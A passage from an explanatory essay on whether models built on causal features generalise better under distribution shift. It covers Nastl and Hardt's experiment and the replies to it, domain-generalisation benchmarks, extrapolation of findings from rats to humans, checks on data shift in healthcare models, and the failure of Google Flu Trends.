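A fitted curve can also go wrong when the causal relationship stays the same. Suppose fertiliser adds 10x − x² to a crop, where x is the dose, and farmers have so far used doses between 0 and 2. A straight line fitted to evenly spread doses in that range is about 8x + 0.67, and within the range it is never wrong by more than 0.67. At a dose of 8 it predicts an increase of about 65, while the true figure is 16. The effect of fertiliser hasn't changed, but the farmers had no data on doses high enough to damage the plants. This weakens the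 worst-case theorem, because the very large interventions it considers are also the ones most likely to push the inputs outside the observed range. The theorem avoids this problem only by assuming that the relationship is linear everywhere.

The philosopher of science Nancy Cartwright raises a more basic doubt about whether causal relationships are as widely invariant as this discussion assumes. *Causal inference and random trials* (2013) quotes a passage by her and Jeremy Hardie that begins "Causal principles are not universal" and explains that they vary with place and time. A trial can establish that a policy worked where the researchers tried it without establishing that the same causal principle holds elsewhere.

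Rol and Cartwright (2012) argue in *Warranting the use of causal claims* that causes seldom work alone. They call the other things a cause needs its helping factors, and argue that each study is likely to have its own mix of them. Suppose text-message reminders raise clinic attendance by 20 percentage points among people with a mobile phone and do nothing for anyone else. A well-run trial in a town where 90% of patients have phones will find an average effect of 18 points, but the same programme will add only 6 points in a town where 30% have them. Rol and Cartwright also think that researchers describe causes too concretely. The cause in the first town was perhaps a reminder that people would notice, which in the second town might be a letter.

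Defenders of invariance can reply that phone ownership is just a missing variable. The effect among phone owners is 20 points in both towns, so a model that includes ownership would transfer correctly. This is right in principle, and it fits Haavelmo's view that there may be a more autonomous relation behind any fragile one. But someone has to suspect that phones matter before they can include ownership in the model, and the trial in the first town provides little evidence of this because nearly everyone there has a phone. In *Will This Policy Work for You?*, Cartwright objects for similar reasons to the demand that predictions about economic development rest on randomised trials.

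Cartwright attributes causal regularities to what she calls a nomological machine. Her 1997 definition, quoted in *The Well-Being Machine* (2018), describes a stable enough arrangement of parts, in a stable enough environment, whose repeated operation produces regular behaviour. The regularity lasts as long as the arrangement does. In *Causal laws, policy predictions, and the need for genuine powers*, she adds that such arrangements typically have visible markers that people can learn to recognise, although these can be unreliable guides to whether the arrangement is in place. For the clinic in the second town, the obvious marker to check is how many of its patients have given it a mobile number.

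## Do models built on causes predict better in new settings?

Real data seldom meet all the conditions of the guarantee for causal predictors, so experiments are needed to find out whether causal features help in practice. Nastl and Hardt tested whether models restricted to causal features generalise better, using 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics. They trained models in some domains and tested them in others.

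### How the experiment sorted the features

Each task is a yes-or-no prediction, such as whether a person has diabetes or whether a student will get a question right. Nastl and Hardt sorted the features of every task by hand, using published research, government sources and the advice of a medical practitioner. They called a feature causal only if it almost certainly affects the outcome and it is hard to argue that the outcome affects the feature. A wider group, the arguably causal features, also includes features that affect the outcome but may also be affected by it, and features that plausibly but not certainly affect the outcome.

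Only education, former smoking, sex and marital status met the strict standard for diabetes. Marital status met it because research links stress in a marriage to the disease. Diet, exercise, alcohol and current smoking are arguably causal, since they affect the risk of diabetes but people often change these habits after a diagnosis. The anti-causal features are high blood pressure, high cholesterol, heart disease, heart attacks, strokes and health insurance. Insurance is anti-causal because the cost of treating diabetes gives people a reason to get cover.

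The strict standard left some models with very little to work with, as these five tasks show.

| Task | All features | Arguably causal (including causal) | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 25 | 17 | 4 |
| Income | 23 | 15 | 4 |
| Voting | 54 | 36 | 8 |
| ASSISTments (students' answers) | 15 | 13 | 9 |
| Hospital mortality | 7,491 | 1,445 | 5 |

The main runs involved about 42,000 models, from boosted decision trees to neural networks. For each method and set of features, the researchers kept the version that scored best on held-out data from the training domains, as anyone without data from the new domain would have to. They then compared these versions by their accuracy in the new domain and by their shift gap, which is that accuracy minus accuracy in the training domains. A model that scores 80% in the training domains and 76% in the new domain has a shift gap of −4 percentage points.

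### Models with every feature came out ahead

In all 16 tasks, the models that used every feature had the highest accuracy in both the old and the new domains, though some leads were within the error bars. No causal selection of features clearly beat the full set. The arguably causal features also did at least as well as the strictly causal ones in every task.

In seven tasks, the causal models also lost significantly more accuracy between domains than the models with every feature. They lost less only for hospital mortality, because they predicted the more common outcome for almost everyone.

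In 7 of the 16 tasks, the causal models did much the same as a model that always predicts the majority outcome. Such a model's accuracy equals the majority's share, so its shift gap only measures how that share changes. Those seven tasks therefore provide little evidence about whether causal mechanisms persist, because the models had hardly learned any. They do show how much predictive power a user gives up by keeping only the features that experts are sure about. Nastl and Hardt also repeated the comparison with balanced accuracy, which averages the success rates for the two outcomes, so always choosing the common one scores no better than random guessing. Their findings held under this measure too.

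In the five tasks that had anti-causal features, a model using only those features did no better than a constant guess in the training domains. In two of the five, it did extremely badly in the new domain. Yet adding the anti-causal features to the causal ones improved accuracy in the new domain in all five tasks.

Two features that are informative together can each look useless alone, because a yes-or-no prediction changes only when the probability crosses 50%. Suppose the odds of diabetes are 1 to 6 among people who have neither obesity nor high blood pressure, and each of the two triples the odds. Someone with only one of them has odds of 3 to 6, or a probability of 33%, so the model still predicts "no". Someone with both has odds of 9 to 6, or 60%, so the model predicts "yes".

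Knowing the causal structure does not by itself justify excluding symptoms from a predictive model. *Scoping review of methodology for aiding generalisability and transportability*, a survey of clinical prediction models, describes two practices that are both called causal selection.

One practice, as the review (2024) explains, keeps only the causes of the outcome. The other keeps the outcome's Markov blanket, the set of variables that makes all others redundant for predicting it. This set includes effects as well as causes. In the earlier example of lung disease, only the second practice would keep the breathing test.

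Nastl and Hardt also tried algorithms designed to find stable relationships automatically. One, invariant risk minimisation (IRM), looks for a summary of the inputs for which the same prediction rule works best in every training domain. Eight tasks had enough training domains to use such algorithms, but the algorithms did not improve on ordinary models trained on the arguably causal features in any of these tasks.

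Algorithms designed to infer causes from the data did no better. Invariant causal prediction selected a cause in only 1 of the 6 tasks where the researchers applied it. Another method, the PC algorithm, selected causes in 4 of 14 tasks, and one of these was plainly backwards: the number of weeks a person had worked in the past year was listed as a cause of unemployment.

Some of the sorting was bound to be wrong, so the researchers removed causal features one at a time, added others one at a time to the arguably causal set, and drew 500 random sets of features for each task. Only a few of the sets they tested predicted significantly better than the full set. These were all from ASSISTments, the task about students' answers, and all lacked the feature that records which skill a question tests, such as rounding. Leaving it out made predictions in the new domain more accurate, even though the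 skill tested clearly affects whether a student answers correctly. Nastl and Hardt have no explanation for this. Perhaps rounding is easy for students who have just practised it and hard for others, so a model would learn a level of difficulty that doesn't apply in the new domain.

### Why might more features be safer?

Nastl and Hardt suggest a simple reason for their results. If every domain is a positive reweighting of every other, the best possible classifier in one is also the best in the rest. "Positive" means that every kind of case found in one domain also occurs in the others, though perhaps rarely. Ordinary methods often come close to the best possible classifier on tables with fairly few features, so a user may as well include every available feature.

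This works if the weights depend only on the inputs, which makes the change a covariate shift. If the weights could also depend on the outcome, then in the first example, giving extra weight to the cases in group B that had the event could raise the group's event rate from 40% to 60%. The best guess for B would then change from "no" to "yes".

That example also showed that accuracy can remain steady when a concept shift makes a model's probabilities wrong. An insurer that sets premiums from those probabilities would lose customers or money. The experiment is therefore better evidence about yes-or-no decisions than about uses that depend on exact probabilities.

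The shifts in these datasets are differences between existing groups and places, not the results of interventions on the inputs. Nastl and Hardt accept the worst-case theorem for causal predictors but doubt that its assumptions are realistic for data like theirs. They also note that social scientists don't expect causal effects to be universal. For example, smaller classes may have improved teaching outcomes in Tennessee but helped much less in California. They think it is up to supporters of causal methods to provide real datasets on which these methods succeed.

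### Were the causal features really stable?

Machlanski and colleagues replied in 2025 that the experiment had not tested the theory under the conditions it requires. They re-examined the income, public health insurance and voting datasets, which had the three largest gaps between the causal models and the models with every feature. Many of the features labelled causal had some of the largest concept shifts, including place of birth and race in the income data, and age and difficulties with sight or memory in the insurance data. Many features not labelled causal had hardly shifted, so models that used them had reliable information that the causal models lacked.

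Machlanski and colleagues conclude that either the labels were wrong or the datasets lacked some of the causes. The second explanation is plausible because a missing cause can make a relationship differ between places, as phone ownership did with the text-message reminders.

They also criticise Nastl and Hardt for not checking whether features were stable before including them. That is a fair criticism of the experiment as a test of the theory, but needing such a check makes the theory less useful to someone choosing features. Such a person has expert opinion about causes, as Nastl and Hardt did, and perhaps data from a few domains. If the data are good enough to show which features are stable, the user can keep those features whether or not they are causes. Knowledge of causes would add most by warning of a change that hasn't yet happened in any domain, since the data can't reveal it.

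To show when causal features do win, Machlanski and colleagues generated artificial data from the equation

y = ax + s bᵀr + noise

where x is the causal feature, r is a list of features they call non-causal, a and b are fixed, and the noise has a variance of 1. The number s is 1 in training. In testing it is either 1 again or −1, which reverses the relationship between r and y. They fitted one linear model to x alone and another to all the features. The model with all the features did better when s stayed at 1, and the causal model did better when s became −1.

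In a simple case, we can calculate how much the effect of r must change before the causal model predicts better. Let r be a single feature, independent of x, with variance 1, and let a = b = 1. The full model learns to predict x + r, so its mean squared error is 1 + (1 − s)². The causal model predicts x, so its error is 1 + s². The full model's error is 1 when s = 1 and 5 when s = −1, while the causal model's error is 2 in both cases. The errors are equal at s = 0.5, so the causal model predicts better only if r loses more than half its original effect.

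However, the experiment is flawed because the supposedly non-causal features appear in the equation that produces y. If that equation describes a mechanism, r causes y just as x does, and changing s changes how y is produced, which the theory of causal predictors rules out. Machlanski and colleagues stipulate that r is non-causal. Had they called r the cause and x the non-cause, the causal model would have done worse on the same data at s = −1, with an error of 6 against 5. The experiment shows that a model predicts worse when it relies on a relationship that reverses. To connect this with causation, r would have to be an effect of y, like the breathing test.

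### Do the usual tests contain the right kind of shift?

A similar dispute had already arisen over images. Comparisons of methods had used different datasets, model designs and ways of choosing the final model, which made claims of progress hard to judge. In *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization*, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz (2020) built DomainBed, a set of tests drawn from seven image datasets, each with several domains. They found that carefully tuned ordinary training, which minimises the average error on the training data, matched the best special methods.

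Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, argue that most such tests cannot show an advantage for causal methods. In most of the popular datasets they examined, models that are more accurate in the training domain are also more accurate in the new one, a pattern known as accuracy on the line. They take this as a sign that the test lacks the shift it is supposed to contain, one that makes it harmful to rely on spurious correlations (statistical shortcuts that work in training but are unstable).

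Suppose one model tells cows from camels by their shape and is right for 85% of pictures in any setting. Another uses the background, grass or sand, and is right for 98% of the training pictures. If the background still matches the animal in 90% of the new pictures, the second model is still more accurate, by 90% to 85%, and a test on those pictures would make relying on the background look harmless. The shape model is more accurate only when the match falls below 85%, so a test has to include a change that large to show the advantage of using shape.

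Such failures also occur outside artificial examples. *Better Benchmarks for Safety-Critical AI Applications* (2025), an account of this research from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, describes a model that learned to recognise collapsed lungs in X-rays by detecting chest tubes, which doctors insert only after a diagnosis. The skin-cancer classifier that relied on surgical ink had the same weakness.

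A test across several hospitals could easily miss the problem, because patients get tubes after diagnosis in all of them. The diabetes task has the same limitation. Its domains are racial groups within one health survey, and in every group the survey records strokes and heart attacks that may have followed the disease. Those features can predict well across all the groups and still do little to help spot diabetes before it has done any damage. To detect this, a user has to check when each input arises, because measuring accuracy in another group won't show it.

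Still, the argument about benchmarks cannot show how often causal methods would help. If a test counts as well specified only when relying on spurious features does harm, then by design it favors models that avoid those features. Such a test is right for checking whether a method resists a dangerous shift. Existing domains that people didn't choose for this purpose are better evidence of how common such shifts are, at least among the kinds of data people have collected. Salaudeen and colleagues recommend getting some of the benefits of both by looking for natural interventions, such as a pandemic, that changed the data without a researcher planning it.

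A good average can also hide harmful shifts within a test. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, developed a method that searches the new domain for groups of similar cases in which models that are more accurate in the original domain are no longer more accurate in the new one. They found such groups in widely used benchmarks. Because the method searches for failures, its results show that they exist but not how often a user would meet them. Still, a hospital may find a model unacceptable if it fails one recognisable group of patients, even if its average accuracy is excellent.

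How well special methods compare with others also depends on whether we measure average or worst-case accuracy. *Target Conditioned Representation Independence (TCRI)* (2022) presents a method that tries to separate causal from anti-causal information. On real datasets, its average accuracy was competitive with that of other methods, but its accuracy in the worst domain was higher.

### Tests with the shift built in

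Researchers can guarantee a harmful shift by building it into a dataset. In Colored MNIST, a well-known example, handwritten digits are coloured red or green. *OoD Bench* (2022) explains that colour is strongly correlated with the correct label, but the correlation flips between the training and test data. The paper distinguishes this flip from diversity shift, which dominates many other datasets and arises because each domain has its own features, such as a different style of picture.

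*Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a simplified version in which shape determines the label and colour is a shortcut. At the strongest correlation tested, a model trained in the ordinary way reached about 99% accuracy on the training data and 14% on the new data. A model restricted to shape stayed near 85% on both. This result confirms that the theory works when its conditions hold, but the researchers chose the shift and told the causal model which feature to use.

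A method that has to discover the stable feature for itself gains much less. In the version of Colored MNIST used by *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026), a model that saw only grey images, and so could not use colour, was 82% accurate on the new data after training on 500 images. IRM reached 72% and ordinary training 69%, a gap about as large as the variation between runs. Increasing the training set to 2,000 images helped far more than using IRM did, raising the three figures to 93%, 91% and 90% respectively.

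Salaudeen and Koyejo (2024), in *Causally Inspired Regularization Enables Domain General Representations*, offer a reason why results vary so much between problems. They divide the causal graphs in the literature into those where ordinary training across several domains already finds the stable information and those where it doesn't. A special method can be expected to help only with the second group, so a user would need some idea of the graph before choosing a method.

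Other experiments more closely match the interventions in the theory. *Incorporating Interventional Independence Improves Robustness against Interventional Distribution Shift* (2025) compares models' accuracy on ordinary data and on data from interventions. An intervention cuts a variable off from its usual causes, so a model's internal features for the variable and for those causes should also become independent. In the paper's case study, every model that lost a lot of accuracy had features that remained dependent. But some models with dependent features lost little accuracy, so dependence was a warning sign, not proof of failure.

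Causal features succeeded more clearly in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors* (2025), which tests ways to predict whether a language model's answers will be correct. The researchers compared signals that play a causal role inside the model with signals that only correlate with correct answers, then changed the questions by adding typing errors, rephrasing them or switching to another language. A method based on the causal signals did best in 8 of 10 such tests. Researchers can alter the parts of a language model to find out what each one does, whereas Nastl and Hardt had to judge from the literature whether marital status causes diabetes.

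### A theory of how people value lotteries

Causal knowledge can also shape a model's equations without removing any of its inputs. Economists have long built models this way. Liang (2025), in *Using Machine Learning to Generate, Clarify, and Improve Economic Models*, notes that machine learning can now outperform classic economic models in predicting the results of bargaining, choices under uncertainty and people's future jobs and wages. Such comparisons usually don't show which kind of model would predict better for people or situations outside the data used to fit them.

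Five economists tested this with data on lotteries from 44 groups of experimental subjects, which they treated as domains. Each lottery offers a prize z₁ with probability p and otherwise a prize z₂. The task is to predict its certainty equivalent, the sure sum of money that a subject considers just as good as the lottery. One of their theory-based models was cumulative prospect theory, which gives a lottery the value

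w(p)v(z₁) + (1 − w(p))v(z₂).

The function v describes how much people value sums of money, and w describes the weight they give a probability, which can be higher or lower than the probability itself. The shapes of both functions depend on four parameters fitted to the data. The economists compared this theory with black boxes, flexible algorithms that assume no theory of choice. One was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees.

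Within a single group, the black boxes predicted slightly better. They had lower errors than the economic theories in 38 of the 44 groups, and prospect theory's error was on average 1.06 times that of the random forest. The economists then trained each model on one group and tested it on another, for every pair of groups. They divided its error by the lowest error that any of the models could have achieved if fitted directly to the second group. A ratio of 1 means that the transferred model predicted as well as the best model fitted to the second group.

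For prospect theory, the middle 90% of these ratios ran from 1.02 to 2.62, and for the random forest from 1.02 to 6.42. Both models often transferred well, but the random forest's bad cases were much worse. The ranges also serve as forecast intervals for a new pair of groups. With 44 groups, one of them used for training, and limits at the 5th and 95th percentiles, the chance that a new ratio falls inside the range is at least

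2 × 0.95 × (43/45) − 1,

or about 81%. The guarantee is lower than 90% because the next group may be unlike the ones already seen. It also requires that the groups, old and new, be independent draws from the same population of groups. That is the logic of random sampling again, applied to whole domains instead of single cases.

Prospect theory lost its advantage over the random forest when the economists looked only at 30 groups from a study that covered 30 countries. Subjects in 29 of the groups valued the same 27 lotteries, and those in the other group valued 23 of these. The two models' ranges of transfer error were now indistinguishable. People in different countries may value the same lottery differently, which is a concept shift, but neither model has any information about tastes in the new country. Both predict from what they learned in the old country and make similar errors.

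An economic theory can predict better than a decision tree when the lottery is new. Suppose both are trained only on a lottery that pays $10 or nothing with equal chances, which people value at $3. They must then predict the value of a lottery that pays $20 with a probability of 10% and $10 otherwise, which people value at $11. The decision tree predicts $3 again. The economic theory predicts just under $11, because its formula takes account of the new prizes and implies that nobody would value the lottery at less than its smallest prize.

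The full data support this. In three of the groups, every lottery had the same two prizes and only the probabilities varied. Using a simple rule fitted to the results, the random forest's estimated error was about 5.5 times that of prospect theory after training on one of these groups, and about 1.4 times after training on any other. The large failures thus came mainly from covariate shift, in which the new inputs lay outside what the training data covered.

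Prospect theory's success doesn't contradict Nastl and Hardt, because the two experiments restricted their models in different ways. Nastl and Hardt's causal models had fewer inputs but could fit curves of almost any shape. Prospect theory and the random forest had the same inputs, the prizes and the probability, all of which influence the answer. The theory helped by limiting the shapes the relationship could take, much as knowing that too much fertiliser harms a crop would have helped the farmers whose straight-line prediction failed. We therefore can't use the lottery data to decide whether to drop a symptom from a medical model.

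A theory of this kind can be wrong, and a fixed formula cannot correct its errors by learning from data. *Teaching Economics to the Machines* describes a neural network for pricing options, which are contracts that give the right to buy or sell something at a set price. The network is trained first on data simulated from an economic model and then on real data. It priced options substantially better than either the economic model or a network trained on real data alone. The simulated data can cover market conditions that the real data lack, and the real prices can correct the theory wherever there are enough of them.

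## How can one judge whether a new setting is similar enough?

Prospect theory gave sensible values for new lotteries, but it contained no information about tastes in a new country, so someone has to find out how the new setting differs from the old one. In *Across the Boundaries* (2008), the philosopher of science Daniel Steel described a problem with this that he called the extrapolator's circle. Showing that the new setting resembles the old one may require knowing so much about the new setting that one no longer needs to extrapolate.

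Khosrowi (2019), in *Extrapolation of causal effects*, gives the example of an experiment in population A that finds X causes Y through an intermediate step, Z. A researcher who wants to know whether X also causes Y in population B could check that X affects Z there and that Z affects Y. But those two findings would already answer the question, so the experiment in A would add nothing.

One approach, which Steel calls simple induction, is to assume that a result carries over unless there is a known reason why it shouldn't. In *Escaping the extrapolator's circle*, a review of Steel's book, Trott objects that this makes extrapolation easiest to justify where we know least, since someone who knows nothing about two settings also knows of no difference between them. Simple induction has only a fair record in cancer testing. Gold, Manley and Ames (1992) report in *Extrapolation of Carcinogenicity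 Between Species* that about 75% of chemicals that cause cancer in one rodent species also do so in a second. Those are closely related animals in similar experiments. A National Academies text cites a suggestion that results agree no more often between rodents and humans than between rats and mice.

### Tracing a mechanism from rats to humans

Steel's remedy is comparative process tracing, which compares two mechanisms only at selected stages. His main example is aflatoxin B1, a poison produced by mould. It causes liver cancer in rats, but researchers had not found that aflatoxins cause cancer in mice. People exposed to it also had more liver cancer, but many of them carried hepatitis B, a major cause of the same disease. Giving people the poison would be unethical, so researchers had to find another way to tell whether humans respond to it more like rats or like mice.

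1. Trace the process in the animal. In rats, the body converts aflatoxin into a compound that binds to DNA in liver cells. Those cells then have unusually many mutations of one particular kind. The same mutation appeared in active cancer-promoting genes of exposed rats, but not in unexposed ones.
2. Identify the stages at which the species are likely to differ and a difference would matter. Metabolism is an obvious candidate, since it often determines whether a substance causes cancer.
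3. Compare the species at those stages, preferably late in the process. The first phase of metabolism is similar in mice, rats and humans. In the second phase, mice detoxify the compound very effectively, but rats and humans don't. Human cells in the laboratory also develop the same mutation as rat cells.

Steel concludes that the rat is the better model for humans. Nobody had to follow the whole process in a living person, because of what Khosrowi calls a bottleneck. If every route from the poison to the cancer passes through one late stage, any earlier difference between the species either shows up at that stage or doesn't affect the outcome.

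Comparing the bottleneck provides no evidence about what comes after it. The main evidence on whether a mutated cell then becomes a tumour in a living person is still the higher cancer rates among exposed people.

The conclusion is also less precise than a predictive model needs. The theorem behind the method, set out in *Comparative process tracing* (Russo, 2009), implies that aflatoxin promotes cancer in humans if the routes from aflatoxin to cancer in rats don't work against one another and at least some people have the mechanism intact. It doesn't establish how many people aflatoxin affects or how much it raises their risk. Human cells had more of the DNA damage than rat cells, so the risk to rats may be a lower limit for humans. But the human cells were in a dish and the rat cells in living animals, and Trott notes that a sceptic would want to compare cells under the same conditions.

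### When the event has never happened in the new setting

Khosrowi doubts that process tracing will help much in predicting the effects of policies. In the aflatoxin case, people had already been exposed to the poison and some already had cancer, so the researchers only needed to work out what had caused it. A government usually wants to predict the effect of a policy it has not yet adopted.

His example is a programme that gave out free insecticide-treated bed nets in population A and reduced malaria there. The nets work only if people hang them properly, and in some places people have used them for fishing. Nobody in population B has ever had a net, so no analysis of B's existing records can show whether people there would hang them properly.

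Economists often adjust for differences between populations by reweighting, but this doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a school programme raises test scores by

b + gW

points, where W is the weekly hours of extra lessons. In A, b = 4, g = 2 and W = 3, so the effect is 10 points. If pupils in B have only one hour of extra lessons, reweighting gives a prediction of 6 points. But if pupils in B look down on classmates who need extra lessons, g might be −2 there, and the true effect would be 2 points. To estimate g in B, a researcher would normally have to run the programme there, which would reveal the effect without any help from A.

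This objection is about statistical records from the target population. Khosrowi still considers process tracing promising and suggests combining it with other evidence. Researchers could test the insecticide on mosquitoes caught in B and ask people there what they would do with a free net. People may overestimate their diligence, or give whatever answer they think will get them a net. But even with honest answers, researchers wouldn't know how much malaria the nets prevent, so they would still need the trial in A.

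Predictive models are often easier to check, because fraud, sepsis and hospital readmission already happen in the places where a new user wants to predict them. Testing a pattern also takes much less data than learning it. If a model predicts an event rate of 40% for a group, the outcomes of 100 such cases from the new setting are enough to estimate the true rate with a standard error of about 5 percentage points. That is usually enough to distinguish 40% from 20%, though 100 cases would be far too few to train a new model with many inputs. The circle then becomes a question of how much data to collect, which depends on what the user needs to know. Khosrowi (2021) points out in *What's (Successful) Extrapolation?* that predicting the size of an effect takes stronger assumptions than predicting that there will be one.

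### Checks on the cases and their inputs

Before collecting any outcomes in the new setting, a user can check how cases entered the training data. *A Causal Framework for Mitigating Data Shifts in Healthcare* (Butler, Riley and colleagues, 2026) discusses a model that predicts readmission with heart failure, trained at a specialised hospital with strict admission rules. In the example, heart failure and severe asthma are unrelated in the general population, but either can get a person admitted.

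Suppose that 20% of local people have heart failure and 10% have severe asthma. Of every 1,000 people, 20 have both, 180 have only heart failure, 80 have only asthma and 720 have neither. A hospital admits everyone with either condition and 5% of the rest. Of its patients with asthma, 20% have heart failure. Of those without asthma, 180 out of 216, or 83%, do. A model trained on these patients would learn that asthma predicts a lower chance of heart failure. In a community hospital that admits everyone with either condition and half of the rest, only 33% of patients without asthma have heart failure.

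Someone who knows the admission rules can foresee this problem, but can't tell from them whether heart failure takes a different course elsewhere. Russo complains that writers on extrapolation often fail to distinguish between generalising from a sample to its own population and generalising to a different one. Good sampling supports only the first kind of generalisation.

One can also check, without outcome data, whether the new inputs lie within the range of the old ones. If training temperatures run from 35 to 42 °C and a new hospital sends values around 100, it is probably recording them in Fahrenheit. But each value can be in range even when the combination is new. A dataset may include two-year-olds and people who weigh 90 kg without including a two-year-old who weighs 90 kg.

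Such gaps are unavoidable when a model has many inputs. Twenty yes-or-no inputs have about a million possible combinations, so a hospital with 50,000 past patients has seen at most 5% of them. The range check is therefore best at finding large mismatches. It cannot detect a concept shift, in which the same inputs lead to different outcomes.

### Checks that need outcomes

A developer can set aside whole hospitals for testing, or train on earlier years and test on later ones. This imitates deployment much better than setting aside random rows, but each hospital counts as only one observation of how hospitals differ, however many patients it has. If a developer has tested a model at four hospitals and the next is a random draw from the same population of hospitals, the model has a one in five chance of doing worse there than at any of the four. Reducing that chance to 5% takes 19 tested hospitals.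 The forecast intervals for lotteries used similar reasoning. A test on later years provides little reassurance if nothing important changed in those years, and testing on more held-out hospitals won't reveal a fault they all share, such as the chest tubes in X-rays of collapsed lungs.

If a model does worse in a new setting, the user can work out how much of the drop in accuracy comes from covariate shift and how much from concept shift. In the earlier example with two groups, the model estimated an event rate of 10% for A and 40% for B, and B made up 20% of the training cases. Suppose B makes up half of the new cases and its true rate there is 60%. The table shows the mean squared error of the estimates, counting an event as 1 and no event as 0.

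| Cases | Mean squared error |
|---|---|
| Training cases | 0.120 |
| Training cases, reweighted so that half are from B | 0.165 |
| New cases | 0.185 |

Covariate shift accounts for 0.045 of the increase and concept shift for the other 0.020. No correction to the model would remove the 0.045, because outcomes in B are harder to predict than outcomes in A even for someone who knows the true rates. Changing the estimate for B to 60% would remove the 0.020.

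Mean squared error can mislead here, as accuracy did in the earlier example. If B's rate had fallen to 20%, the error on the new cases would be 0.145, lower than the reweighted figure, because outcomes are easier to predict when events are rarer. A user should therefore also compare the estimated and observed rates within each group.

Reweighting also requires the training data to include every kind of case that occurs in the new setting. If the distribution of an unrecorded variable such as poverty changes, the method classifies that change as a concept shift. Butler and colleagues stress that the same statistical change can come from an altered mechanism, a hidden common cause or biased selection, and that each needs a different solution.

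### Checks on measurement and timing

Butler and colleagues begin with an imaginary sepsis model that fails at a second hospital. The investigators notice that the inputs differ and try reweighting, but it doesn't help. They then discover that the two hospitals use different monitors, which give different readings for the same patient. The model needed a conversion between the two devices. The investigators could have learned this by putting both monitors on a few dozen patients, without waiting for a case of sepsis.

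Definitions change too. The criteria for sepsis used to focus on inflammation and now focus on failing organs, so the word covers a different group of patients. COVID-19 had no diagnosis code of its own until April 2020, so hospitals recorded early cases as pneumonia or acute respiratory distress.

A better test can change survival rates without changing anyone's health. Suppose 80 of 100 patients with early-stage cancer survive, and 30 of 100 with late-stage cancer. A more sensitive scan then moves 20 patients from the early to the late group, and 10 of those 20 survive. Survival rises from 80% to 87.5% in the early group (70 of 80) and from 30% to 33% in the late group (40 of 120). The total is still 110 survivors, but a model trained on the old staging now underestimates survival in both groups.

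Coding manuals, equipment records and sudden jumps in an input's average can all reveal changes like these. They are less useful for subjective measures such as the Glasgow coma scale, a consciousness score that can vary with the assessor. Even if two hospitals measure everything identically, they may treat their patients differently.

A test should also cover predictions as far ahead as the model will make in use. More can happen to a patient in twelve hours than in four, so a model that predicts well over four hours may not do so over twelve. The test should also compare the model with what people could know at the time without it. If official flu figures are two weeks old when they appear, a model for the current week is useful only if it improves on a forecast from those figures. Passing such a test shows that the model is worth having under present conditions, but not that those conditions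 will last.

### Listing what may differ between hospitals

Butler and colleagues propose designing medical models in four stages. Developers first decide what to predict, from which inputs and in which settings. Second, they draw a causal graph and add a node for each thing that may change between settings, with arrows to the variables it would affect. Third, they check which solutions are feasible with the available data and resources. Finally, they choose one.

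Suppose a model predicts whether a patient will have severe dementia within two years from a biomarker for Alzheimer's disease and whether the patient takes donepezil, a drug for its symptoms. If the model was trained on data from a clinic that prescribes the drug only when symptoms are advanced, a prescription is a sign that severe dementia is close. The model would then greatly overestimate the risk for patients on the drug at a clinic that prescribes it at the first signs of disease.

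In the graph, the loss of brain cells influences the biomarker, the prescription and the outcome, while the clinic's policy influences only the prescription. To judge whether the two clinics are similar enough, the developers can therefore ask how advanced the disease is when doctors at the new clinic prescribe donepezil. Someone there can probably tell them over the phone. If the answer differs from the original clinic's, the developers can leave the prescription out of the model, or adjust for the new policy if they have data from the new clinic. They can also test how much the change would harm the model and keep the prescription if the harm is small.

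Other examples from the paper lead to similar questions.

| What may differ | Question for the new hospital | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Admission | Which patients does the hospital turn away? | Reweight the cases, if data exist on people it did not admit |
| Photographs of skin | Do doctors mark suspicious areas first? | Remove the marks from the training images |
| Body mass index | Do staff measure patients or ask them? | Convert one kind of figure to the other |
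| Sepsis | Which criteria define a case? | Relabel the old cases and retrain the model |

This partly answers the extrapolator's circle, because each question concerns one mechanism, and answering it usually takes much less evidence than a full study of the new hospital. But leaving out an arrow is also an assumption. The dementia graph has no arrow from the clinic to the biomarker, so anyone who uses it assumes that every clinic's laboratory measures the biomarker the same way. A difference that nobody thinks of won't appear in the graph or in the list of questions.

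Butler and colleagues acknowledge that real causal graphs are often incomplete, and that differences in professional norms or in how work is organised may be hard to express in them. Their three case studies illustrate the method but don't test whether models designed this way do better than others.

### Google Flu Trends

Google Flu Trends used Google searches to estimate the share of US doctor visits that were for flu-like illness. It was meant to match the official figure from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), which typically appeared two weeks late. In February 2013, *Nature* reported that Google's estimate was more than double the CDC's. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) found that Google's estimate had been too high in 100 of the 108 weeks from 21 August 2011.

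The trouble had started with the choice of search terms. Google's developers compared 50 million terms with only 1,152 data points. If each irrelevant term had a one-in-a-million chance of closely matching the flu record, about 50 would have matched, more than the 45 terms the model used. The developers noticed that searches about high school basketball matched the record, because the basketball and flu seasons coincide, and they removed such terms by hand. The first version of the model then completely missed the 2009 flu pandemic, which did not follow the usual winter pattern.

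Testing the model on a whole held-out winter would probably not have revealed this weakness, since flu and basketball coincide every winter. Checking the range of the training data would have been more useful, because it covered only winter epidemics. From those alone, the developers could not tell whether a search term followed flu or merely winter, so they had no grounds to expect the model to detect an outbreak in another season.

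Google updated the model in 2009, and the later overestimates probably had a different cause. In June 2011, Google reported that its search engine now suggested additional search terms. In February 2012, it reported that the search engine now showed possible diagnoses to people who searched for symptoms such as a cough. Both changes could have increased flu searches without any increase in flu. The evidence is circumstantial, because Google had not published the terms in the model. But searches for flu treatments rose and fell with the model's errors, and media alarm, the usual explanation, does not easily account for two years of overestimates.

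Flu Trends' developers could have caught this in advance by checking for changes in measurement. The model's inputs came from a search engine that Google was constantly changing, and Google announced the first of these two changes about two months before the 108 weeks began. For each change, the developers could have asked whether it would affect how often people searched for the model's terms.

Comparing the model with older official figures would also have shown that it added little even when it worked. A 2010 study had already found that it was not much more accurate than a simple projection from CDC data. In Lazer and colleagues' test, its average error was 0.486 percentage points, while a model based on past CDC figures had an error of 0.311. Combining the two reduced the error to 0.232, so the searches did contain useful information.

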